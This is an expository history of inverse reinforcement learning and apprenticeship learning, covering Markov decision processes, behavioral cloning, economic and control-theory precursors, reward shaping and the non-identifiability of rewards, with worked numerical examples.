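# The origins of inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning, 1998 to 2010

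## What does inverse reinforcement learning ask?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behavior. The agent can be a person, an animal or a machine. Researchers express the goals as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation the agent might be in, and assume that the agent acts to collect a high total over time. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) derived three algorithms for it. The name comes from reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a designer writes down a reward and a program searches for behavior that earns a lot of it.

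### Driving as a Markov decision process

Both problems use the same model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process (MDP). *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as its running example. In that example, a state is the situation at one moment, including the car's lane and speed and the positions of the other cars. An action is something the driver can do next, such as braking or moving one lane to the left. The result of an action is uncertain, because the car behind may or may not make room, so the model uses transition probabilities to give the chance of each next state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there.

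A policy is the driver's rule of conduct. It gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state, including states the driver will rarely or never reach. The reward function R gives a number to each state (in some versions, to each state and action). The last ingredient is the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A drive through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on earns the discounted return

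R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10, and a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Since traffic is partly random, the same policy produces different returns on different days. The value of a policy, written V, is its expected return from a given starting state. The action value, written Q, is the expected return from taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state.

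In the forward problem, someone supplies the reward along with the rest of the MDP, and the task is to find an optimal policy. Standard algorithms can compute one if the transition probabilities are known; otherwise, a reinforcement learning program has to try actions and learn from the rewards that follow.

In the inverse problem, the learner has the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, but not the reward function. It also has either the expert's whole policy or, more realistically, a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states, usually with the actions taken in them. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as finding the reward function that best explains this behavior.

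### Rewards as weighted features

A highway has far too many possible states for anyone to infer a separate number for each of them from a few hours of driving. Most of the early work therefore restricts the reward to a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Each feature φᵢ measures one thing a driver might care about, such as whether the car has just hit another or whether it is in the middle lane. The designer chooses the features. The learner has to find the weights w, which determine how much each feature matters and in which direction.

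Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is the sum, with the same weights, of each feature's expected discounted total along the drive. Abbeel and Ng call these totals the feature expectations of the policy, μ(π), and the value from a random start is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations are therefore equally good under every choice of weights.

Changing the weights can change which behavior is best, as an invented example shows. Suppose γ = 0.9 and there are three features, each either 1 or 0 at every step: the car has just collided, the car is in the middle lane, and the car is at full speed. Their weights are −0.8, 0.05 and 0.15. A driver who stays in the middle lane behind a slow truck forever collects a total of 10 on the lane feature and nothing on the others, which is worth 0.5. A driver who moves into the left lane and stays at full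 speed collects 10 on the speed feature, which is worth 1.5, so overtaking is better. If the last two weights were swapped, staying behind the truck would be better by the same amount.

However, the original weights can favor behavior that their designer did not intend. Suppose that overtaking always began with a collision, after which the car drove on. The value of overtaking would be 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, which is still more than 0.5, so the optimal policy would be to crash. Abbeel and Ng say that they can drive competently but do not believe they could write down the reward for driving well. In practice, they report, engineers adjust the weights by hand until the behavior looks right, and this labor is one of the motives for inferring a reward from a driver instead.

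### Copying the actions instead

A more direct way to learn from a driver is to leave the reward out and copy the actions. A program can do this by recording many pairs of state and action, then using supervised learning (fitting a function to examples of inputs with their correct outputs) to predict the action from the state. Urbančič and Bratko (1995) recount in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja* that the artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie proposed this method for skills that operators can show but not describe, and named it behavioral cloning.

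The standard early example is the road-following neural network in *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989), built to steer a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its input was a 30-by-32-pixel camera image, a coarser image from a laser range finder, and one unit recording whether the road had looked lighter or darker than its surroundings. Its output was a row of 45 units representing turns from sharp left to sharp right. After training, the network drove the van at half a meter per second along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus.

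Pomerleau trained this first version on 1,200 artificial road images, and the program that generated them also supplied the correct turn for each. Later accounts often say that it copied a person, but it did not. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) describes the version that introduced a human driver, which learned in under five minutes while a person drove.

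The change exposed a problem that Pomerleau had foreseen in 1989. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of returning to it. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes his remedy. Software shifted each camera image sideways in steps of 25 centimeters, seven to the left and seven to the right, as if the van had strayed, and adjusted the driver's steering direction for each shifted position. It worked, and the van drove itself at up to 20 miles per hour. But the corrected steering directions came from Pomerleau's own knowledge of where the van should be on the road, not from the driver, so he had put the goal in by hand.

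*Learning to Fly*, by Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), applied cloning to a flight simulator. Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times, taking off, making two turns and landing, while the simulator logged every movement of the controls. According to *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001), this produced about 90,000 recorded events. The researchers divided the flight into seven stages and used a program to build four decision trees for each stage, one each for the elevators, rollers, thrust and flaps. A decision tree is a series of nested if-then tests. One take-off tree, for example, pulled the stick back if the plane was moving and its nose was still below a certain angle, and otherwise held the pitch level.

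The trees flew the plan very smoothly, because the procedure that simplified them also removed many of the pilots' slips and corrections. Each pilot needed a separate set of trees, since one person can hold an altitude with the throttle and another can hold it with the elevators. Nothing in a tree represented what the pilot was trying to do. Bain and Sammut connect this to the method's main weakness, which is that the clone can fail entirely in a situation outside the range of the training data.

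Small errors can take a clone into such situations. Bagnell (2015) explains this in *An Invitation to Imitation* with a car in a video game. When the learned policy steers slightly wrong, the car moves a little off center, where there are few recordings. The next error is then more likely, and it takes the car to a position even less like those in the recordings. Ordinary supervised learning does not have this problem because its predictions do not affect later inputs.

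Suppose a policy errs with probability ε at each step on the states the expert visits, and a drive has T steps. If an error had no effect on later steps, the expected number of errors would be Tε. In the worst case, a single error causes errors at every step that follows, and the expected number grows in proportion to T²ε. With a thousand steps and an error rate of one in ten thousand, the expected number per drive is 0.1 in the first case and about 50 in the second. In the game Bagnell describes, the cloned driver failed three or four times a lap, and it never drove a clean lap however many extra recordings it was trained on.

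A reward function can in principle help because it still gives a number in states the expert never entered. A car on the shoulder can use it to compute which actions lead back to a good state, even if no demonstration began there. This depends on the inferred reward being right about the shoulder. Another remedy, called DAgger, involves no reward. The teacher supplies corrections while the learner drives, and Bagnell reports that the game-playing car nearly stopped failing when trained this way. DAgger needs a teacher who stays available, whereas the methods of the period mostly worked from existing recordings.

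### Three names that overlap

Writers have used "inverse reinforcement learning", "apprenticeship learning" and "inverse optimal control" almost interchangeably, although work under these names does not always have the same goal.

Inverse reinforcement learning, in its strict sense, is the problem of finding an expert's reward function, or at least one that accounts for the expert's behavior. A biologist who wants to know what a foraging bee is optimizing needs such a function but doesn't need a robot that can forage.

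The goal of apprenticeship learning is competent performance. Abbeel and Ng define it as learning from an expert, which includes behavioral cloning. Their own method guesses the weights of a reward function, finds the best policy under those weights, and repeats. Although their paper has "inverse reinforcement learning" in its title, they say the method may never recover the expert's actual reward. They promise only a policy that performs about as well as the expert under that reward.

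Inverse optimal control is the oldest of the names. It comes from control theory, where Bagnell traces the problem to work by Rudolf Kalman in 1964. Control engineers minimize a cost, while reinforcement learning researchers maximize a reward, but this changes only the sign. Bagnell prefers the older name because "reinforcement learning" ordinarily means learning in an environment whose workings are unknown, and the inverse methods usually assume they are known. He therefore sees these methods as inverting optimal control and considers the name "inverse reinforcement learning" somewhat misleading.

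Other sources make this distinction differently or not at all. The entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in the *Encyclopedia of Machine Learning* (2011), lists inverse optimal control as a synonym. Arora and Doshi separate the two, but say that inverse optimal control seeks a map from states to actions, which is close to what Michie called cloning and the reverse of Bagnell's usage. Bagnell's account fits the history better. For the work of 1998 to 2010, it is useful to classify methods by whether they return a reward or a policy, regardless of what they were called at the time.

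### What the early methods took for granted

Most methods from this period rely on a few shared assumptions. The first is known dynamics, meaning that the learner has the transition probabilities, or at least a simulator to use in their place. Without either, a learner watching a car stay behind a truck cannot tell whether the driver likes it there or the car's engine is too weak to overtake.

The second assumption is that the designer has listed the right features. If the driver is keeping to the right because an exit is coming up, and no feature represents exits, the learner has to attribute the behavior to something else, perhaps a preference for the right-hand lane. Abbeel and Ng show that when the features cannot express the true reward exactly, their guarantee weakens in proportion to the size of the part left out.

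The expert must also be reasonably good at the task. Ng and Russell began by assuming that the observed behavior is optimal. Abbeel and Ng relaxed this by assuming that the expert tries to maximize the reward "without necessarily succeeding", though their learner then aims only to do as well as the expert. A learner that allows for no mistakes will interpret a missed exit as a wish to stay on the highway. But some assumption about the expert's skill is unavoidable, because a learner that puts no limit on the expert's mistakes can infer nothing from what it observes. Even when all of these assumptions hold, many reward functions, including one that is zero everywhere, make the same driving optimal.

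## What was proposed in 1998, and what came before it?

Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998 at the Conference on Computational Learning Theory (COLT), a meeting on the mathematics of what machines can learn from data. His contribution, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, is three pages long. Later accounts of his proposal include his 2000 paper with Andrew Ng and the survey by Arora and Doshi.

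According to these accounts, an observer infers the reward from measurements of an agent's behavior over time and in varied circumstances. The observer may also know what the agent senses and how its environment works. Arora and Doshi say Russell had models of human and animal behavior in mind, because such models are hard to specify directly.

Some researchers were already using reinforcement learning to model animals. The reading list in the *Encyclopedia of Machine Learning* entry includes two such models from 1995, one of foraging bees and one of birds learning to sing. Anyone who builds a model like this has to give the simulated animal a reward. If the simulated bee then behaves differently from real bees, the modeler may have guessed the wrong reward, or bees may not learn by reinforcement. This problem doesn't come up in chess, because the rules define winning. A bee's reward is unknown,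 so researchers have to find it by experiment.

Bees also show why a reward function is hard to guess. A real bee may weigh nectar, which might be the only reward in a simple model, against flight distance, time, and the danger from wind and predators. Ng and Russell saw no obvious way to fix the relative weights in advance.

An experiment could estimate one of them. In an invented example, a bee values nectar at 1 per unit and dislikes distance at c per meter. It can fly 100 meters for 2 units of nectar or 400 meters for 5 units, and it chooses the nearer flowers. Then 2 − 100c is greater than 5 − 400c, so c is more than 0.01. The experimenter then moves the farther flowers to 200 meters and puts 4 units in them, and the bee chooses those instead. Now 4 − 200c is greater than 2 − 100c, so c is less than 0.02, and the two choices together place the weight between 0.01 and 0.02. However, if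 the nearer flowers were also sheltered from the wind, the bee might have first chosen them for the shelter rather than the shorter distance. The experimenter would have to vary wind and distance separately, which is one reason to observe behavior in varied circumstances.

### From animals to robots

Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, quoted in Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gave two motives for inverse reinforcement learning. The first, as before, was to model human and animal learning. The second was to build an "intelligent agent that can behave successfully in a particular domain" by inferring its reward from an expert's behavior. Ng and Russell knew that a program could copy the expert's policy directly, but they preferred to learn the reward because it often gives a much shorter description of the same behavior.

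Four years later, engineering had become the main motive. Abbeel and Ng mention biology and economics only in a footnote. They begin with the work of adjusting rewards by hand, which they call a significant barrier to the wider use of reinforcement learning and optimal control. They base this on conversations with engineers in industry and their own experience with several robots. This testimony is credible, but they give no figures for how long the adjusting takes or how often it fails.

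They note that a driver's true reward might be "personal happiness", which is easy to say in English but hard to write as the function of lanes, speeds and distances that a program needs. Parents teaching a teenager to drive face a similar difficulty, and they solve it by demonstrating.

Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. A designer might give it +1 for any action that brings its speed closer to that of a nearby car already on the freeway, and −1 for any action that does the opposite. This reward encourages the car to match speeds but doesn't discourage it from merging dangerously close to the other car, so the designer has to add a term for distance and balance it against the term for speed. Arora and Doshi accept that a rough reward is good enough in many domains. The engineering motive is therefore strongest for tasks with several conflicting goals,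 which also made the bee hard to model. None of these early motives was about giving machines human values, which was proposed later.

### Does a reward transfer better than a policy?

The best-known argument for learning a reward is that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Learning from humans*, a 2018 article in The Gradient, attributes these words to Ng and Russell and presents them as a plain assertion. Abbeel and Ng use the same words more cautiously, calling the idea a presupposition of the whole field of reinforcement learning.

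"Succinct" is the easiest part to defend. A driving policy has to give an action for every arrangement of cars on the road, while a reward might consist of half a dozen weights. But someone who has only the weights needs a model of the traffic and a lot of computation to work out the actions.

"Robust" and "transferable" concern what happens when the environment changes. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with observing that a reward transfers better than a policy. They explain that even a small change in the dynamics, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, can make a learned policy unusable while the reward stays the same.

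The invented driver behind the slow truck shows how this works. As before, staying there is worth 0.5 and a clear road 1.5, but now a crash ends the drive and has a value of −8. On a dry road overtaking always succeeds, so the driver overtakes. Then the road freezes, and one attempt in five ends in a crash. The value of overtaking is now

0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × (−8) = −0.4,

which is worse than staying behind the truck. A program that has copied the driver's policy will go on overtaking. A program that has the driver's reward, and knows the new odds, can recompute the best action and stay where it is.

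But the second program needs the right reward, and the recordings from the dry road may not supply it. Nobody crashed in them, so a reward that assigns 0 to a crash fits them as well as the true one does. With that reward, overtaking on ice has a value of 1.2, so the program wrongly overtakes. It would do the same with any crash value above −3.5. More recordings from the same dry road wouldn't help, because all these rewards lead to the same driving there.

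In an extreme case, a reward can fit the expert perfectly and transfer no better than a copy of the expert's policy. Suppose the reward is 1 for doing whatever the expert did in the same state, and 0 for anything else. The expert's policy is optimal under this reward however the environment changes, because following it always earns the maximum. The reward only restates the policy, so it would still reward the car for overtaking on ice. Rawat and Rust give a version for experts who act with some randomness, where the reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it. This reward fits the observed behavior exactly but generally differs from the true reward. They also describe a large family of rewards that all predict the same behavior in the original environment but can predict different behavior once the transition probabilities change.

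Rawat and Rust describe an experiment from well after this period, in which Fu and colleagues (2018) tested the problem by disabling two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, after training. An ant trained with GAIL, a method that trains a policy until a second program cannot distinguish its behavior from the expert's, failed completely. Another method, AIRL, is designed to separate the reward from the effects of the dynamics, and with the reward it produced, the ant developed a new crawling gait. However, AIRL's theoretical guarantee holds only if each action in a given state always has the same result and the true reward depends only on the state, not on the action.

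Observing an agent in varied circumstances, as Russell proposed, is another way to find a reward that transfers. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), by Cao and colleagues, proves, in Rawat and Rust's summary, that an agent's behavior in two environments determines its reward up to a constant if the environments' dynamics differ enough. In the driving example, recordings from both the dry road and the icy one would at least rule out the reward that ignores crashes. The claim of 2000 therefore holds for the true reward, but not necessarily for a reward inferred from behavior in a single environment.

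### Earlier inverse problems

Economists had made much the same argument for inferring preferences. Rawat and Rust trace it to work in the 1940s at the Cowles Foundation, an economics research institute. They also cite Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a model of people's preferences predicts the effects of a new government policy better than a summary of their past behavior does.

Their own example is Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because the tax has varied so little, past behavior provides hardly any evidence about the effects of a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences from their behavior under the high tax, then simulated other tax rates. In their model, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on gasoline would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.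 The tax is part of the environment, as the ice was for the driver, and the prediction again depends on inferring the right preferences.

The closest precursor of inverse reinforcement learning is a study that John Rust, the co-author of that survey, published in 1987. He analyzed how Harold Zurcher, who managed bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace each bus's engine. A replacement is expensive, but so is running an old engine that may break down. Rust used records of the buses' mileage and engine replacements to estimate the costs that would explain Zurcher's choices. He modeled the problem as a Markov decision process, with mileage as the state, "keep" and "replace" as the actions, and the costs as a negative reward.

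The records were hard to explain with a standard MDP, which normally has one best action in each state. An optimal manager would therefore replace every engine above a certain mileage and keep every engine below it. A real manager may keep one engine and replace another at the same mileage, and no choice of costs can explain both decisions if mileage is all that matters.

Rust's solution was to assume that the manager knows things the economist does not. Zurcher might have heard an engine making a strange noise, for example. The model represents such information by adding a random amount to the value of each action, which the manager sees and the economist doesn't. If these amounts follow a particular bell-like distribution, called the extreme value distribution, the probability of replacing an engine at mileage x has a simple formula:

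P(replace | x) = exp(Q(x, replace)) / [exp(Q(x, replace)) + exp(Q(x, keep))]

Here Q is the action value without the random amount, measured in units of the scale of that randomness. If the manager replaces one engine in ten at some mileage, the odds are nine to one in favor of keeping the engine, so the value of keeping it is higher than that of replacing it by log 9, or about 2.2. We can therefore infer the differences between action values from choices, but not their absolute levels.

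To estimate costs from these differences, Rust guesses the cost parameters and solves the MDP for that guess. He then computes how probable the actual records would be, adjusts the parameters to make them more probable, and solves the MDP again. Rawat and Rust call this the nested fixed point algorithm, because each step of the outer search requires solving the whole forward problem. Many later methods in inverse reinforcement learning have the same two loops. The results still depend on assumptions about the form of the costs, which cannot be checked against the data. Rust wanted to understand and predict a manager's decisions, not to build a machine that could replace the manager.

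Control theory had an even earlier inverse problem. In his 1964 paper *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman started with a control rule and asked which cost functions, if any, would make it optimal. He considered linear systems, in which the state changes in proportion to the current state and the control, and quadratic cost functions, which penalize squared quantities.

The simplest case takes only a few lines. Suppose a ship is off its heading by an angle x, and the controller can directly set the rate u at which x changes. The cost at each moment is qx² + ru², where q is the penalty for being off course and r is the penalty for turning. With both penalties positive, the forward problem has the solution

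u = −kx, with k = √(q/r).

The inverse problem is to find the penalties q and r from k. If the ship's controller uses k = 2, then q/r = 4, so its behavior is optimal for someone who penalizes squared deviation four times as heavily as squared turning rate. Penalties of 4 and 1 fit, but so do 8 and 2, or 40 and 10. A controller with a negative k would turn the ship farther off course, and no pair of positive penalties makes that optimal. Kalman started with a complete control rule, whereas Rust had only records of what somebody did.

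Researchers who studied movement worked in a less formal way. A person reaching for a cup could move the hand along countless paths and at countless speeds, yet people's reaches look much alike. In 1984 Neville Hogan proposed that such movements minimize jerk, which is the rate of change of acceleration. Abbeel and Ng cite this as an explanation of limb movement in primates. The cost is the total squared jerk over the movement. For a straight reach of length D that begins and ends at rest, the cheapest movement puts the hand at

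D(10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵)

after a fraction τ of the time has passed. The speed rises smoothly, peaks at the halfway point at 1.875 times the average, and falls in the same way. A 30-centimeter reach that takes one second should therefore peak at about 56 centimeters per second, which an experimenter can check.

Uno and colleagues proposed a different cost in 1989, the total squared rate of change of the torques, or turning forces, at the joints. Abbeel and Ng cite it as an explanation of human movements that involve several joints. The two costs predict similar paths for many ordinary reaches, but their predictions can differ when the dynamics change. If an experimenter attaches a spring to the hand, the minimum-jerk path stays the same because jerk depends only on the motion. The spring changes the torques needed to follow that path, so the minimum-torque-change model can predict a new one.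 In both cases, researchers thought of a cost themselves rather than using an algorithm to search for one, then computed the movement it implied and compared that movement with real ones. Abbeel and Ng point out that people usually constructed such reward functions by hand.

Atkeson and Schaal (1997) came close to the idea a year before Russell's proposal. They had a robot arm follow a trajectory that someone had demonstrated. Abbeel and Ng call this an exception to the usual practice of copying actions, because the robot had a reward that penalized the squared distance from the demonstrated path. The path came from the demonstration, but the researchers had already decided that the goal was to stay close to it. This is reasonable when the task is to reproduce a motion, but Abbeel and Ng observe that it would fail on a highway, where the traffic is different each time and another vehicle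 may block the demonstrated path.

### What was new in 1998

Before Russell, Rust had already inferred an objective from behavior, using an MDP and real records. Rawat and Rust say the economic and machine-learning traditions originated independently. That seems right about the methods, since Rust maximized the probability of the data, while Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* used linear programming, a standard technique for optimizing a weighted sum under linear constraints. But the machine-learning researchers knew of related work, and Abbeel and Ng refer readers to Ng and Russell's paper for a discussion of examples from economics.

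Russell contributed a general question, and a name for it, that did not depend on any one kind of agent or task. It could apply to a bee, a driver or a robot's teacher. Reinforcement learning researchers normally supplied the reward, but here they had to discover it. Ng and Russell then connected this scientific question to the practical question of how to give a machine its task.

The generality also made the problem harder. Earlier work had narrowed the possible answers in advance. Kalman allowed only quadratic costs, Rust estimated a few cost parameters, Hogan and Uno's group each proposed a single formula, and Atkeson and Schaal left only the path unspecified. Ng and Russell's first algorithm could assign a separate reward to every state. With that much freedom, many different sets of rewards can explain almost any behavior, so an algorithm needs some further reason to choose one.

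## Why does behavior not determine a single reward?

An observer who knows exactly what an expert does in every state and exactly how the environment works still cannot work out the expert's reward. Russell had noticed this by 1998, according to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. A choice shows only that it was at least as good for the expert as the alternatives, and many different rewards would make that true.

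### A test for candidate rewards

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins by describing every reward function that makes a given policy optimal. The derivation takes a few lines when the number of states is finite and the reward depends only on the state.

Let R be the column of rewards for all the states. For each action a, let P_a be the table whose row for each state gives the probabilities of the next states after taking a there. Let a₁ denote the expert's choice in every state, so that it might mean braking in one state and changing lanes in another. This relabeling does not affect the algebra.

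The value of a state under the expert's policy is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

V = R + γP_a1 V, and therefore V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inverse exists because γ is less than 1. Each entry of the inverse is the expected number of visits to one state by an expert who starts in another, with later visits counting for less.

The policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays. In other words, the expert must not be able to gain by taking another action once and then going back to the policy. A departure doesn't change the reward of the current state, since R depends only on the state. It changes only where the expert goes next. So P_a1 V must be at least as large as P_a V in every state, and substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

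(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every other action a

On average, the expert's action must lead to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action, assuming the agent follows the expert's policy afterward.

The condition is a set of linear inequalities, one for each state and each action that the expert did not take there, so the first algorithms could use linear programming. More than one reward satisfies these inequalities. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all, and so does the sum of any two rewards that satisfy them.

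### An example with two states

Take two states, A and B, and two actions, "go to A" and "go to B", which always succeed. The expert always goes to B. With γ = 0.9, an expert in B collects R(B) at every step, so V(B) = 10R(B). An expert in A collects R(A) once and then moves to B for good, so V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B). Going to B is at least as good as going to A if V(B) − V(A) is not negative, and

V(B) − V(A) = R(B) − R(A).

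The condition reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A) for any discount factor. The rewards (R(A), R(B)) = (0, 1), (5, 6) and (0, 0) all satisfy it. The values of A and B are 9 and 10 under the first reward, 59 and 60 under the second, and both zero under the third. The reward (0, 0) is degenerate because always going to A would also be optimal under it.

### Changes that leave behavior alone

Changing the rewards from (0, 1) to (5, 6) adds 5 to the reward of each state. This raises the value of every policy by 50, so the best policy remains the best. The same holds for any constant in a task that never ends. If the agent can end the task, however, adding a constant can change what it does, because a bonus at every step gives it a reason to keep going.

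Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged, so rewards of (0, 10) explain the behavior as well as (0, 1). An expert who never makes a mistake therefore shows which state is better but not how much better.

A less obvious change comes from research on how to make reinforcement learning faster. Designers sometimes add extra rewards for progress toward a goal, a practice known as shaping. It can go wrong. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle with a bonus for approaching its destination, and it rode in circles to collect the bonus again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward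 for each move from s to s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why the optimal policy survives, add up the extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does every later term, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. It depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. Without discounting, the intuition is that the extra rewards must add up to zero around any loop (lecture slides, Brown University, 2024), a rule the cyclist's bonus broke.

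In the two-state example, starting with the reward (0, 1) and choosing Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10 gives a new reward of 9 for moving from A to B, −9 for moving from B to A, and 0 for staying in either state. The expert should still always go to B. But the original reward describes someone who enjoys being in B, not someone who enjoys only arriving there, as the new one does.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the designer knows nothing else about the environment, potential-based shaping and positive rescaling, alone or together, are the only changes to the reward that are certain to preserve the optimal policy.

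### What the expert never does

In a single, known environment, many more changes to the reward leave the expert's behavior optimal. If we add a third state, C, that the expert can also reach from anywhere, and the expert still always goes to B, the condition requires only that R(B) be at least as large as R(A) and R(C). Rewards of 0, 1 and 0.9 for A, B and C fit, and so do 0.9, 1 and 0. The expert's behavior doesn't show which state is second best, because the expert can always go to B.

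Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe exactly which rewards are consistent with an expert's behavior. One can choose any value for each state, then set the rewards so that the expert's actions achieve those values and all other actions fall short by any amount.

Real demonstrations leave out still more, since they cover only the states that the expert visits. Suppose every recording of the two-state expert begins in B, so none shows what the expert would do in A. If the reward depends only on the state, R(A) can take any value up to R(B). If it were higher, the expert would have moved to A. If the reward can also depend on the move, even this limit disappears. Staying in A could give a reward of 100 at every step, for a total of 1,000, provided that the move from B to A has a reward of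 -890 or lower. Skalse and colleagues show that, in general, rewards in unvisited states are almost unrestricted, as long as the rewards for moves leading there offset them.

### Mistakes that look like preferences

All of these changes leave the true reward among those that fit the behavior, but an expert's mistakes can exclude it. Suppose the expert wants to be in B but mixes up the two controls and always chooses "go to A". The condition then gives R(A) ≥ R(B), the reverse of what the expert wants. More recordings of the same mistake would make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

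Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a wrong model of behavior as a separate difficulty. An algorithm needs a model of how behavior depends on the reward, but the relationship between people's preferences and their behavior is very complex. If the model is wrong, the algorithm can still return a precise answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the reward is still well defined in such cases but might not be the agent's own.

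The expert with the mixed-up controls has a false belief rather than an odd preference, so an observer may have to infer beliefs as well as preferences. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the wider problem of an observer who is unsure of the agent's whole model of the world, and aims to work out which actions remain possible when conditions change.

### When the ambiguity matters

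Ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. Skalse and colleagues use this test to match sources of data with applications. A robot doing the expert's task in the expert's environment can use (0, 1), (5, 6) or the shaped reward, since it goes to B with any of them.

The zero reward is an exception because it makes every destination equally good for the robot. Skalse and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the expert takes each optimal action at least some of the time, so an expert who never goes to A must consider A worse. Ng and Russell's condition allows ties between actions, so it doesn't exclude the zero reward.

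Two rewards with the same best policy can also lead to different results in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning programs people use in practice often aren't guaranteed to find the best policy. If a program falls short, it matters how the reward ranks the other policies, and the two rewards can rank them differently.

Changes in the dynamics cause more serious problems. Both rewards above fit the expert perfectly in the three-state example, but if someone locks B, the robot goes to C under one reward and to A under the other.

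Shaping can cause a similar failure, depending on how the program stores the reward. Suppose a fault swaps the controls, so that "go to B" now leads to A and "go to A" leads to B. If the program stores the shaped reward by the change of state, it still earns 9 for getting from A to B, and it works out that it should now press "go to A". If it instead stores the reward by state and action, it earns 9 whenever it presses "go to B" in state A, so it stays in A and presses that button forever.

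Storing a reward for each move isn't a complete solution either. Before the fault, pressing "go to B" in A never left the agent in A, so a learner could assign any reward to that event. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, some reward that fits the old data equally well can take any expected values in the new environment. The result applies to rewards that depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. For simpler rewards, this freedom disappears, but the others remain.

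The other serious problem arises when the reward is read as a description of what someone wants. The original and shaped rewards for B lead to the same actions, but only one of them gives the expert anything for being in B. Someone who wanted to do the expert a favor would need to know which reward is right, and that can't be determined from the recordings.

### An imperfect expert reveals more

An expert who sometimes takes a worse action can reveal more about the reward than one who never does, as long as the observer knows how the mistakes arise. Most of the later theory assumes an agent that maximizes its reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. Such an agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action value, including future bonuses, and λ, the temperature, controls how random the choices are.

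This is the formula Rust used for Harold Zurcher's bus engines. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the two models give identical behavior at λ = 1. Rust attributed the variation in behavior to hidden information, while in the entropy model it is deliberate randomness. An observer cannot determine which explanation is true from any record of states and actions.

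Suppose the two-state expert behaves this way with λ = 1 and goes to B nine times in ten. As with the bus engines, odds of nine to one mean that the two action values differ by about 2.2. Here that difference is 0.9 × (R(B) − R(A)), so R(B) exceeds R(A) by about 2.4. The rewards (0, 2.4) and (5, 7.4) fit, but (0, 1), (5, 6) and (0, 0) no longer do. Only the constant added to both rewards remains unknown. If λ were 2, the same odds would mean that the rewards differ by about 4.9, so the observer can learn the scale of the reward only by assuming a value for the temperature λ.

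A single environment was enough here because the reward depended only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that one is enough in environments without chance if a chain of choices links all the states. Two states are linked directly if the agent can choose to move to either one from the same state. This condition fails for a robot that must move one square up, down or sideways on a checkerboard at every step. Each move takes it to a square of the other color, so no chain links black squares to white ones. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 10 from that of every white one would not change the robot's behavior.

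### Using more than one environment

If the reward can also depend on the action, one environment is not enough. The expert may go to B because B is a good place to be, or because the trip there is pleasant. Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards consistent with a policy π are exactly those of the form

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where v can be any function of the state and E is the average over next states. Whatever v one chooses becomes the value function. With v = 0 everywhere, this is the reward described earlier that merely restates the policy, and the other rewards are shaped versions of it. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With two states and two actions there are four rewards to find. The expert's behavior supplies one set of odds in each state, which leaves two numbers free, and these are the values of A and B.

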